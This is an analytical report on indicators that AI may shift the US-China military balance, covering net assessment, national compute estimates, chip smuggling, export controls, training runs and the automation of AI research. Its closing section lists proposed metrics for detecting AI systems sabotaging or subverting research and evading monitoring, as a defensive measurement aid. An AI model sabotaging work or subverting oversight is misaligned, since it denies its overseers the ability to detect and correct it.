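# Indicators of an AI-driven shift in the military balance between great powers

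## What a shift in the military balance is, and how an indicator can show it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change which of two great powers would win a war between them, and governments want to know early if such a change is coming. Nobody can measure this shift directly without fighting the war. Analysts instead infer the two sides' relative strength from things they can observe, such as purchases of AI chips, orders for drones or new military manuals. An observable quantity or event is an indicator if a change in it alters the probability that a shift is under way. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, whose military is the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

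### Balances and decisive shifts

The military balance is the relative ability of two states to achieve their aims against each other by force, in a given theatre and conflict. It has long been hard to estimate. Marshall (1966), then an economist at the research organisation RAND, complained in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* that the field had plenty of problems and very few accepted methods. He later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades. His description of that office's method, reproduced in *Surviving and shaping long term competitions*, includes doctrine, training, logistics and performance in different environments as well as weapons.

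The list is long because counts of troops and equipment have not always predicted the outcome of wars. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, retells Marshall's example of 1940, when Germany broke the combined French and British armies with roughly equal forces and equipment because it had found better ways of using them. In October 1973, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* (2011), Israel had 375,000 soldiers and 2,100 tanks against some 900,000 Arab soldiers and 4,500 tanks, yet ended the war in the stronger military position. Counts are still useful, though. Skypek notes that the larger force has won most wars, and that in 1940 the Allies had fewer troops in the sector where the main German breakthrough came.

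Distance affects the military balance as much as numbers do. *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon et al., 2015) compared American and Chinese forces in ten areas of operations, from attacks on air bases to nuclear stability. It made each comparison twice, once for an invasion of Taiwan, about 160 km from the Chinese coast, and once for a campaign in the Spratly Islands, about 940 km away. The United States kept a substantial advantage system for system, but geography largely offset it close to China, because the mainland gave Chinese forces large, fairly safe staging areas while American forces had to operate far from home. The study is too old to describe today's forces, but its design is still the right one, because which side is ahead depends on the place and the war.

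A shift in the military balance is decisive if it means one side could expect to win, or to coerce the other, in a conflict whose outcome was previously in doubt. A state can get stronger without causing a decisive shift, for example by doubling its stock of missiles when it would have won anyway or would still lose. It can also gain a decisive advantage around one island but not a thousand kilometres further out.

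### The chain from inputs to advantage

AI reaches the battlefield in six stages: chips and electric power, trained models, military applications, production and fielding, doctrine and training, and performance in war. Each stage depends on the one before it, but can fail even when that one is sound.

Chips and power provide compute, the processing capacity on which developers train and run AI models. A country may have a lot of compute in commercial datacentres but be slow to turn any of it to military use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, suggests measuring this delay as "Compute Mobilization Latency". This is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. In a crisis, a country with less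 compute but closer ties between its datacentres and its armed forces could have the advantage.

Compute then has to yield good models. Pruet and colleagues observe that the developers who first reached each important level of capability spent enormous sums on computing. But better algorithms have also brought fast progress, and many groups are not far behind the leaders. A large lead in chips may therefore produce only a short lead in models.

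*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the exchange ratio, meaning what each side loses for what it destroys, is what counts in war, and that AI changes this ratio when it lets a system costing thousands of dollars reliably destroy one costing millions. This does not require a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available. A state's military strength may therefore not match the quality of its models, because a state with modest models may be the first to build the application that matters, and the state with the best models may never build it.

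Production and fielding come next. Fielding means delivering a working system to ordinary units with the training, spares and procedures to use it, which takes much more than a successful demonstration. Skypek describes a hypothetical country that buys new combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Anyone counting the aircraft would overrate the country for those ten years. Then its economy grows, it buys the munitions, and its position against its neighbour improves sharply, although the number of aircraft has not changed.

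Armed forces must also learn to fight with what they receive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends mainly on how well it is assimilated, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Operators can misuse even a well-made system. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites research that found people prone both to mistrust and to overtrust machines. A crew may therefore ignore a machine's good advice, or follow its bad advice and end up worse off than before.

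Finally, the enemy in a war responds, and an attacker cannot rehearse against the enemy's actual defences. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), writes that a defender can respond to an AI-designed attack on its nuclear forces by deploying decoys, randomising its movements, cutting its systems off from outside networks, and keeping other means of delivery in reserve.

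Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps in the chain succeeds four times in five, given that the earlier ones did. Then only about one build-up in three would get from chips to performance in war, and an observer who saw only the chips and predicted a decisive result would usually be wrong.

### Three routes to a shift

The most dramatic possibility is that a new capability appears suddenly. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He was speaking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He thought AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such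 as a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike", which completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. A state that has lost its cyber forces may still have its missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift by whether they upset the nuclear balance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance.

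A sudden cyber capability would leave few traces. Because it is software, it needs no new factory or fleet and could skip most of the production link. Any evidence beforehand will mostly be found near the developer, such as test results, a decision to restrict who may use a model, or new visits by officials to the company's offices. Mitre wants governments to experiment with the models themselves, partly to find possible pathways to a wonder weapon before somebody else does.

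When a whole force adopts AI slowly, no single system is decisive, and the advantage comes from thousands of improvements in how units find targets, move supplies and make decisions. Mitre calls the result a systemic shift, and cites the history of military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), examines four contests that AI might tilt: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It concludes that the US military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to benefit.

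An adoption drive of this kind is hard to hide because it shows up over years in budgets, orders, new units, rewritten manuals and exercises. But it is difficult to tell when these changes add up to a shift in the military balance. Skypek points out that increases in defence spending can look insignificant year by year and still be substantial in total. The same applies to a force that absorbs AI one battalion at a time.

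Faster science could also upset the balance by producing sensors or weapons decades earlier than anyone expected. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade at that pace would bring a century of ordinary progress, so the science of 2040 would reach the level otherwise expected around 2130. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and these submarines deter because an enemy cannot find them. In this scenario, before the last one first deployed, the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond what planners could have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

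The scenario is a thought experiment, though Pruet and colleagues say it is not pure speculation. Superconductors are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, but they need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using generative AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues also concede that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Some critics fear that it could slow science by improving the predictions of flawed theories enough that researchers keep them.

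On this route, the first step may be the hardest to observe. Discovery used to need many people and a lot of money, so rivals could see some of it. Pruet and colleagues warn that an advance made inside a small datacentre may be essentially impossible to see from outside. A navy would still have to turn the advance into a material, a working sensor and then a network of sensors across an ocean, and those steps involve ships, suppliers and sea trials. An observer would have no evidence at first and a fair amount later, possibly too late to redesign a submarine.

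### Indicators, proxies and diagnostic value

AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that different parties will reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. Analysts therefore use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for things that can't be measured. The number of AI chips in a country is a proxy for its capacity to develop and run AI, and a less direct one for its military strength. Pruet and colleagues propose a somewhat more direct measure, "National Inference Compute", which is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality.

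Some indicators are quantities that rise and fall. Others, called signposts, are single events, such as the founding of a drone force. A threshold is a level of some quantity, fixed in advance, at which the observer changes his judgement. Thresholds make most sense where military effects jump while the measured quantity rises smoothly. Pruet and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Many military operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until one has thought a certain number of decisions ahead. A steadily improving planning system gains little against a given trap until it can plan that many decisions ahead. It can then set traps that an opponent who plans fewer decisions ahead cannot avoid.

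Leading indicators change before the military balance does, and lagging indicators change after it. Earlier signals give more warning, but they often have less diagnostic value, which is how much more likely a signal is if a shift is coming than if it is not.

Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbours are about to move away. She sees them repainting the front door, but learns almost nothing from it, because people do that whether they plan to sell or to stay another twenty years. Some months later a removal van parks outside. Hardly anybody hires one without moving, so she now knows they are leaving, but she finds out only on the day they go.

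Analysts express an indicator's diagnostic value as a likelihood ratio, which warning staffs can use in calculations. The ratio is the probability of seeing the indicator if a shift is happening, divided by the probability of seeing it if no shift is happening. A big order for AI chips has low diagnostic value, because a government preparing a military breakthrough would want the chips, but so would one whose companies sell chatbots. If a navy abruptly abandoned the patrol areas of its missile submarines, that would have higher diagnostic value, because fear of detection is one of rather few reasons to do it.

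### The dispute over speed

How much warning is possible depends on how AI would change the military balance, and the evidence has not settled that question. Some writers expect a fast and decisive change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive. He argues that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" those months could separate roughly human-level AI from systems far beyond it, and he thinks the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Writers who share this view speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that its holder can keep or widen indefinitely, which is much more than a decisive shift in one theatre.

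Others think that adoption takes years and that leads erode. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Americans have mistaken a marathon of diffusion for a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries well prepared for accidents and misuse could overtake the winners of the development sprint. Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds*, recalls that in 1913, a decade after the first flight, armed forces were only beginning to adopt aeroplanes, mostly for reconnaissance. Nothing at the time hinted at the bomber fleets of the Second World War, so his example also shows that slow early adoption can precede a large military change.

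Much of this depends on whether capability improves gradually as resources grow or in abrupt jumps. Pruet and colleagues treat these as limiting cases, with a "spiky" AI in between that is extraordinary in a few narrow fields such as cyber security. For a force that must buy, train and reorganise, the view that change will be slow is stronger because the historical cases support it. But those cases mostly concern machines that had to be built in quantity and needed trained operators, so they are a poor guide to a cyber weapon.

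Nuclear weapons are the other point of disagreement. Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, so even a state with a huge conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This seems a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, because the attacker would be risking its cities on an untested plan. It is a weaker reply to subnuclear dominance, where the stronger side coerces its rival without threatening the rival's nuclear arsenal.

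Leaders may act before the argument is settled. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. He notes that fear of a rival's disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if no such strike were possible. Pruet and colleagues find that a state that is falling behind has little reason to attack if AI helps its rival gradually, but much more if it expects the rival to pull decisively ahead in an abrupt jump.

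## National computing power and training runs

Compute is the best documented of the proposed indicators. A handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, most of them report their sales to investors, and a large stock of chips needs buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. Analysts can therefore estimate each country's compute, but how that compute would affect a war is much less clear.

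### Counting chips

Most estimates of computing power start from chip sales. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the revenue reported by Nvidia and other vendors to estimate how many chips of each type they sold. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Vendors book revenue when they deliver the chips, often to a firm that assembles servers, so the chips may not be running until weeks or months later.

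Customs records count chips by destination rather than by buyer. The import database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with domestic production to estimate which country the chips ended up in. Chinese chipmakers' output is harder to establish, and analysts often estimate it from the supply of parts.

Chip counts need a common unit because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI takes the peak number of operations per second a chip can perform on 8-bit numbers, divides it by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiplies by the number of chips. The result is in H100-equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

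The same arithmetic provides a check on official figures. China put its AI computing capacity in mid-2025 at 788 exaFLOPS, meaning 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 989 × 10¹² of these, so the conversion is

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 797,000,

or about 0.8 million H100e. By the end of September 2026 capacity had reached 2,592 exaFLOPS, up 146 percent in a year, according to a report from a computing conference in Hunan, 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 2.6 million H100e. If it refers to 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals only 1.3 million.

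H100e measure arithmetic, but running a finished model (inference) also depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI has therefore built a second index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to a Russian account of the results, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but 4.6-fold on the inference index. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. The United States forbids their sale to China, so a comparison in H100e probably understates the American advantage in running agents. However, the inference index is calculated from specifications rather than measured performance, and when Epoch AI checked it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

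### Ownership, location and access

Published estimates of national shares of the world's compute differ mainly because they measure different things. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Its customs data indicate that about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) gives a Chinese share of just over 14 percent, taken from press reports that also cite Epoch AI.

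Smuggling explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. Including them would raise the Chinese share by half, to about 8 percent.

Developers also use chips that they neither own nor house. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of theirs, and Epoch AI credits those chips to the cloud companies that own them. Chinese developers rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew in 2025 from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train the model there and fly home with it. A count by ownership would credit those chips to the datacentre's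 owner, and a count by location would credit them to Malaysia, even though they were rented to train a Chinese model.

The computing power a country can access, whether at home or abroad, is therefore the right measure for predicting which models it can build. In a war, the location of the chips would matter more, because the United States could press foreign datacentres to cut off Chinese customers, while smuggled chips inside China would keep running. If the war lasted, the ability to replace chips would also matter. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

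### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is roughly the bottom of the range. The amount above that depends on how much smuggling prosecutors and journalists missed.

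Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from its memory supplies, because advanced chips need high-bandwidth memory and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects 750,000 chips with slower conventional memory, 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. These 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s.

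Huawei would produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much compute, or 6 percent at the extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out during 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Other estimates are similar in scale. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of American output in 2026.

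Market shares can give a very different impression. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to about 34 percent and Huawei's reached about 28 percent, according to shipment figures from the research firm IDC reported by Heffernan. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese designs will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026. IDC and TrendForce probably define the market differently. 80,000 Hours notes that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits, and a count of high-end chips might exclude them.

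Neither market share measures national compute. If Nvidia stopped selling to China, Huawei's share would jump even though China would have less compute than before.

### Adding up China's compute

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, estimated that China would have access to 4.6 million H100e through all channels by the end of the year. In Heffernan's breakdown, about 1.7 million of these are Chinese-made, 846,000 are legally imported, about a million are smuggled, and about a million are rented abroad. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, puts the rented share at 24 percent and the smuggled share at 22 percent. Based on trends before the latest American controls, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented.

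An earlier count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, came to about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026. In a second article under the same title, ChinaTalk tried to reach the total from the other end, by asking how much compute China's AI services need:

- Chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
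- Chips in service do useful work about 55 percent of the time, so inference takes 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000.
- Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
- If only 20 percent of the country's chips are in operation at a given moment, the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30 percent plausible for the last step; 10 percent would give a total of 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million. It is also hard to see why four-fifths of China's chips would sit idle while its developers smuggle and rent more.

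| Estimate | Date | Includes smuggled chips | Includes chips rented abroad | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese official figure | mid-2025 | not stated | no | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, implied total | end of 2025 | yes | no | about 2.0 |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | yes | yes | 2.8 |
| Chinese official figure | September 2026 | not stated | no | 2.6 (1.3 if 8-bit) |
| IFP, in Heffernan | end of 2026 | yes | yes | 4.6 |

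The official figures are consistent with outside estimates if the official ones refer to 16-bit performance and omit smuggled chips. IFP's estimates for Chinese-made chips and legal imports add up to about 2.5 million H100e, close to the official 2.6 million. The match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that Beijing is greatly understating or overstating its legal stock.

### The remote-access rule

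Rented compute was growing faster than any other channel when the US government restricted it. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips that took effect three days later. BIS had previously advised that selling computing services was not an export, because the customer received no hardware or software. The new rule is a significant exception to that guidance (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

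Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a datacentre outside the United States if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates this to about 760 H100s, a very small cluster. The rule also applies to intermediaries, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers remote access used to train models that are then supplied to Chinese entities.

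ChinaTalk now estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, down from its April estimate of more than a third. Among clusters large enough to train advanced models, the share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100e. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of this rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. For the six-month delay in the article's title, the rule would have to stop about half.

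The rule has several loopholes. It does not currently cover datacentres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems. The operator of the two largest Chinese-linked sites in Malaysia earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Officials may struggle to tell which of the operator's chips are used to recommend videos and which to train language models.

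The first effects of America's new chip controls appeared within weeks. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president told analysts the company would train its models more slowly. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so smaller developers will probably suffer more.

The rule requires suppliers to ask who uses the foreign datacentres they sell to, which gives American officials records they lacked. But it also gives Chinese developers a new reason to rent through front companies, so public estimates of rented compute may become less accurate.

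### What a large training run reveals

A training run turns a large body of data into a model. Analysts can estimate its size, in arithmetic operations, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved and the running time. They can also estimate it from the model, as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the model.

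DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed enough about its December 2024 model, V3, to estimate its training computation both from the size of the model and its training data and from chip time. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Running at full speed for that long, the chips could perform about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so they averaged about a third of their peak speed. The two sets of figures are consistent, which makes the disclosure believable.

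V3 also shows that one training run can reveal little about a country's total computing power. DeepSeek trained it for about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, which had roughly 0.25% of the capacity that China reported half a year later. A run proves that a developer could assemble a cluster of a certain size and keep it working, which sets a minimum for the developer's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than an individual run. A country short of chips can still concentrate them on one impressive model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and serving users.

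Developers publish less of this information than they once did. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and Epoch AI's table of leading models has no training-compute figure for GPT-5.2. Chinese developers have another reason not to disclose these details if they trained on chips that American rules deny them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Developers also use much of their compute for inference and for further training after the main run, so an accurate figure for the main run covers only part of the total.

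### From a compute gap to a lead in months

Since 2023, by Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and by between four and fourteen months at different times. IFP puts the current gap at about six and a half months. That is surprisingly short, since IFP also estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute for training. (80,000 Hours applies the 16 to all AI compute, but Heffernan and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* both apply it to training compute, which is easier to square with the 72 and 10 percent in the customs data.)

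According to IFP, a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. China's government has rejected American accusations about distillation, and several Chinese developers deny that it explains their progress.

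If every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead, each of the four doublings in a 16-to-1 ratio adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. A lead of 6.5 months then corresponds to two doublings, or a ratio of 4 to 1. On this assumption, distillation would help Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their chips, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes it.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what the remote-access rule could achieve. If the rule cut China's training compute by a third, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24. With distillation still reducing the ratio by a factor of four, the lead would be 3.25 × log₂(24 ÷ 4), or about 8.4 months, two more than now. If distillation stopped as well, the lead would be about 15 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate of up to nine months from controls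 and a distillation crackdown together. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States curbs both distillation and the evasion of export controls, but it competes with the Chinese developers that such measures would hurt.

The factor of four is the weak point in this argument because it equals the whole difference between the lead that compute predicts and the lead that tests show, and other causes could account for some of that difference. ChinaTalk points to the possible theft of models and to the advantage of coming second, since a follower knows which methods worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers talent as well as distillation. If these other causes matter more than IFP supposes, blocking distillation would lengthen the lead by less than the formula predicts.

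An average lead can also hide a larger one in a field with military uses. A joint American and British assessment cited by Heffernan found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. No one has established how many months of lead would matter. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

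### Compute as a proxy for military strength

The best reason to count commercial chips is that governments can use them without owning them. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law allows the state to requisition civilian property, and the US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of others. Either government can also rent chips. The important measure is then how long the chips take to become useful, which Pruet and colleagues call Compute Mobilization Latency.

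Some military tasks also need a great deal of compute. An intelligence agency can set thousands of AI agents to search software for weaknesses or to sort satellite images and intercepted messages, and the number running at once depends on its chips. If two states had equally good models, the one with five times the inference capacity could examine five times as much enemy code in a week. It would find more serious weaknesses, though not five times as many, because both sides would find the easy ones first.

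American regulators already treat commercial compute as a possible military resource. May 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, describes training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use. But BIS can take this precaution without knowing how much of such compute the PLA uses.

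Much of the fighting that AI has changed so far needs hardly any datacentre compute. A drone that steers itself to a target uses a small onboard chip. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module that fits in a drone, draws 10 to 25 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100. None of the counts above include it. Training the drone's software requires larger computers, but a modest cluster is enough. A state could therefore equip a million drones this way without any visible change in its national compute.

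The military share of each country's compute is a bigger problem, because small differences in it can cancel a large national lead. The customs data give the United States about seven times as much compute as China. If China used 2 percent of its chips for military work and the United States 0.3 percent, the two armed forces would have about the same amount of compute. Nobody outside the two governments knows the real percentages. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It says some of the buyers had ties to defence and intelligence. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention by name, so 56 is a minimum, far below the hundreds of thousands in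 the smuggling estimates.

Military use of AI may be limited by things other than compute, such as a shortage of labelled sonar recordings, a lack of software to connect models to old command systems, or a lack of permission to run them on classified networks. An agency that cannot put secret images into a commercial datacentre gains nothing when that datacentre doubles in size. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan likewise described Chinese policymakers as pursuing several AI races at once, including efficiency and adoption. If China's bet is right, the military gap is smaller than the chip gap suggests.

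A country's total computing power is a reasonable proxy for its potential in cyber operations and intelligence analysis, but a poor one for its potential in a war of drones and missiles. Even for cyber operations, growth in that total, like any other large order for chips, is weak evidence of a shift in the military balance. A transfer of chips from commercial to military work would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can see only traces of such a transfer, such as purchase notices from China's People's Liberation Army.

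To settle how good the proxy is, analysts would have to measure three things that national totals leave out. The first is how many chip-hours each side's armed forces, intelligence agencies and contractors use for each task. The second is how long a commercial datacentre takes to start running classified work, which a government could find out with an unannounced drill. The third is how much more an organisation achieves with more compute. A defence ministry could test this by giving several cyber teams the same models, data and targets but different numbers of chips, then comparing how many weaknesses they find. If teams with twice the chips found no more than the others, the ministry would know that something other than compute was limiting them. The United States could run such trials on its own forces now, but it would have to rely on intelligence for the PLA.

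## Automation of AI research

The Institute for Progress estimates that American AI models lead Chinese ones by about six and a half months. How much that lead matters depends on how quickly developers improve their models, and they now have the models do much of this work. Analysts watch the automation of AI research because it could let a developer, and its country, pull ahead before a rival notices.

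CSET's report on a July 2025 expert workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, describes increasingly automated research as a potential source of major strategic surprise. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and some see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already use. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's acceleration of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

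### How automation could widen a lead

AI researchers think up ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how a feedback loop could form if AI systems took over these tasks. The systems would find improvements that make their successors more capable, and the successors would find further improvements. This process is known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer with enough chips could run many copies of an automated researcher day and night.

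Researchers disagree about how much the supply of chips would limit the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Eth and Davidson explore the possibility that better software alone could keep accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu argue that compute and intellectual labour are complements in frontier experiments, in which case even a million automated researchers would achieve little without enough chips to test their ideas. If Whitfill and Wu are right, automation should favour the United States, which has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If software alone is enough, a Chinese developer with modest clusters could also start such a loop, and its chip purchases would not reveal it.

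Work that AI cannot yet speed up also limits the pace of research. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as the company's model, Claude, wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI makes four-fifths of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a project that took 100 days takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI later makes the remaining fifth ten times faster, the project takes 10 days, and the pace nearly triples. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically but appear as only a small change in the statistics.

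### The proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Four of them mainly concern human control of AI systems: tests of whether monitoring would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, the defect rate of AI-generated work, and the number of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research. The other ten concern how far automation has gone.

| Metric | Sign of more automation | Who could collect it | Commercial sensitivity |
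|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI does better at coding, experiments and replicating papers | Developers, outside testers | Low |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone beats teams that include people | Developers, outside researchers | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | The same score takes much less compute each year | Developers; outsiders roughly | Low to moderate |
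| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger time savings | Developers, with outside survey designers | Low |
| AI use in major decisions | Managers adopt AI recommendations with little change | Developers, reporting to governments in confidence | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours move from coding to directing and checking AI | Developers, with outside software | Low to moderate |
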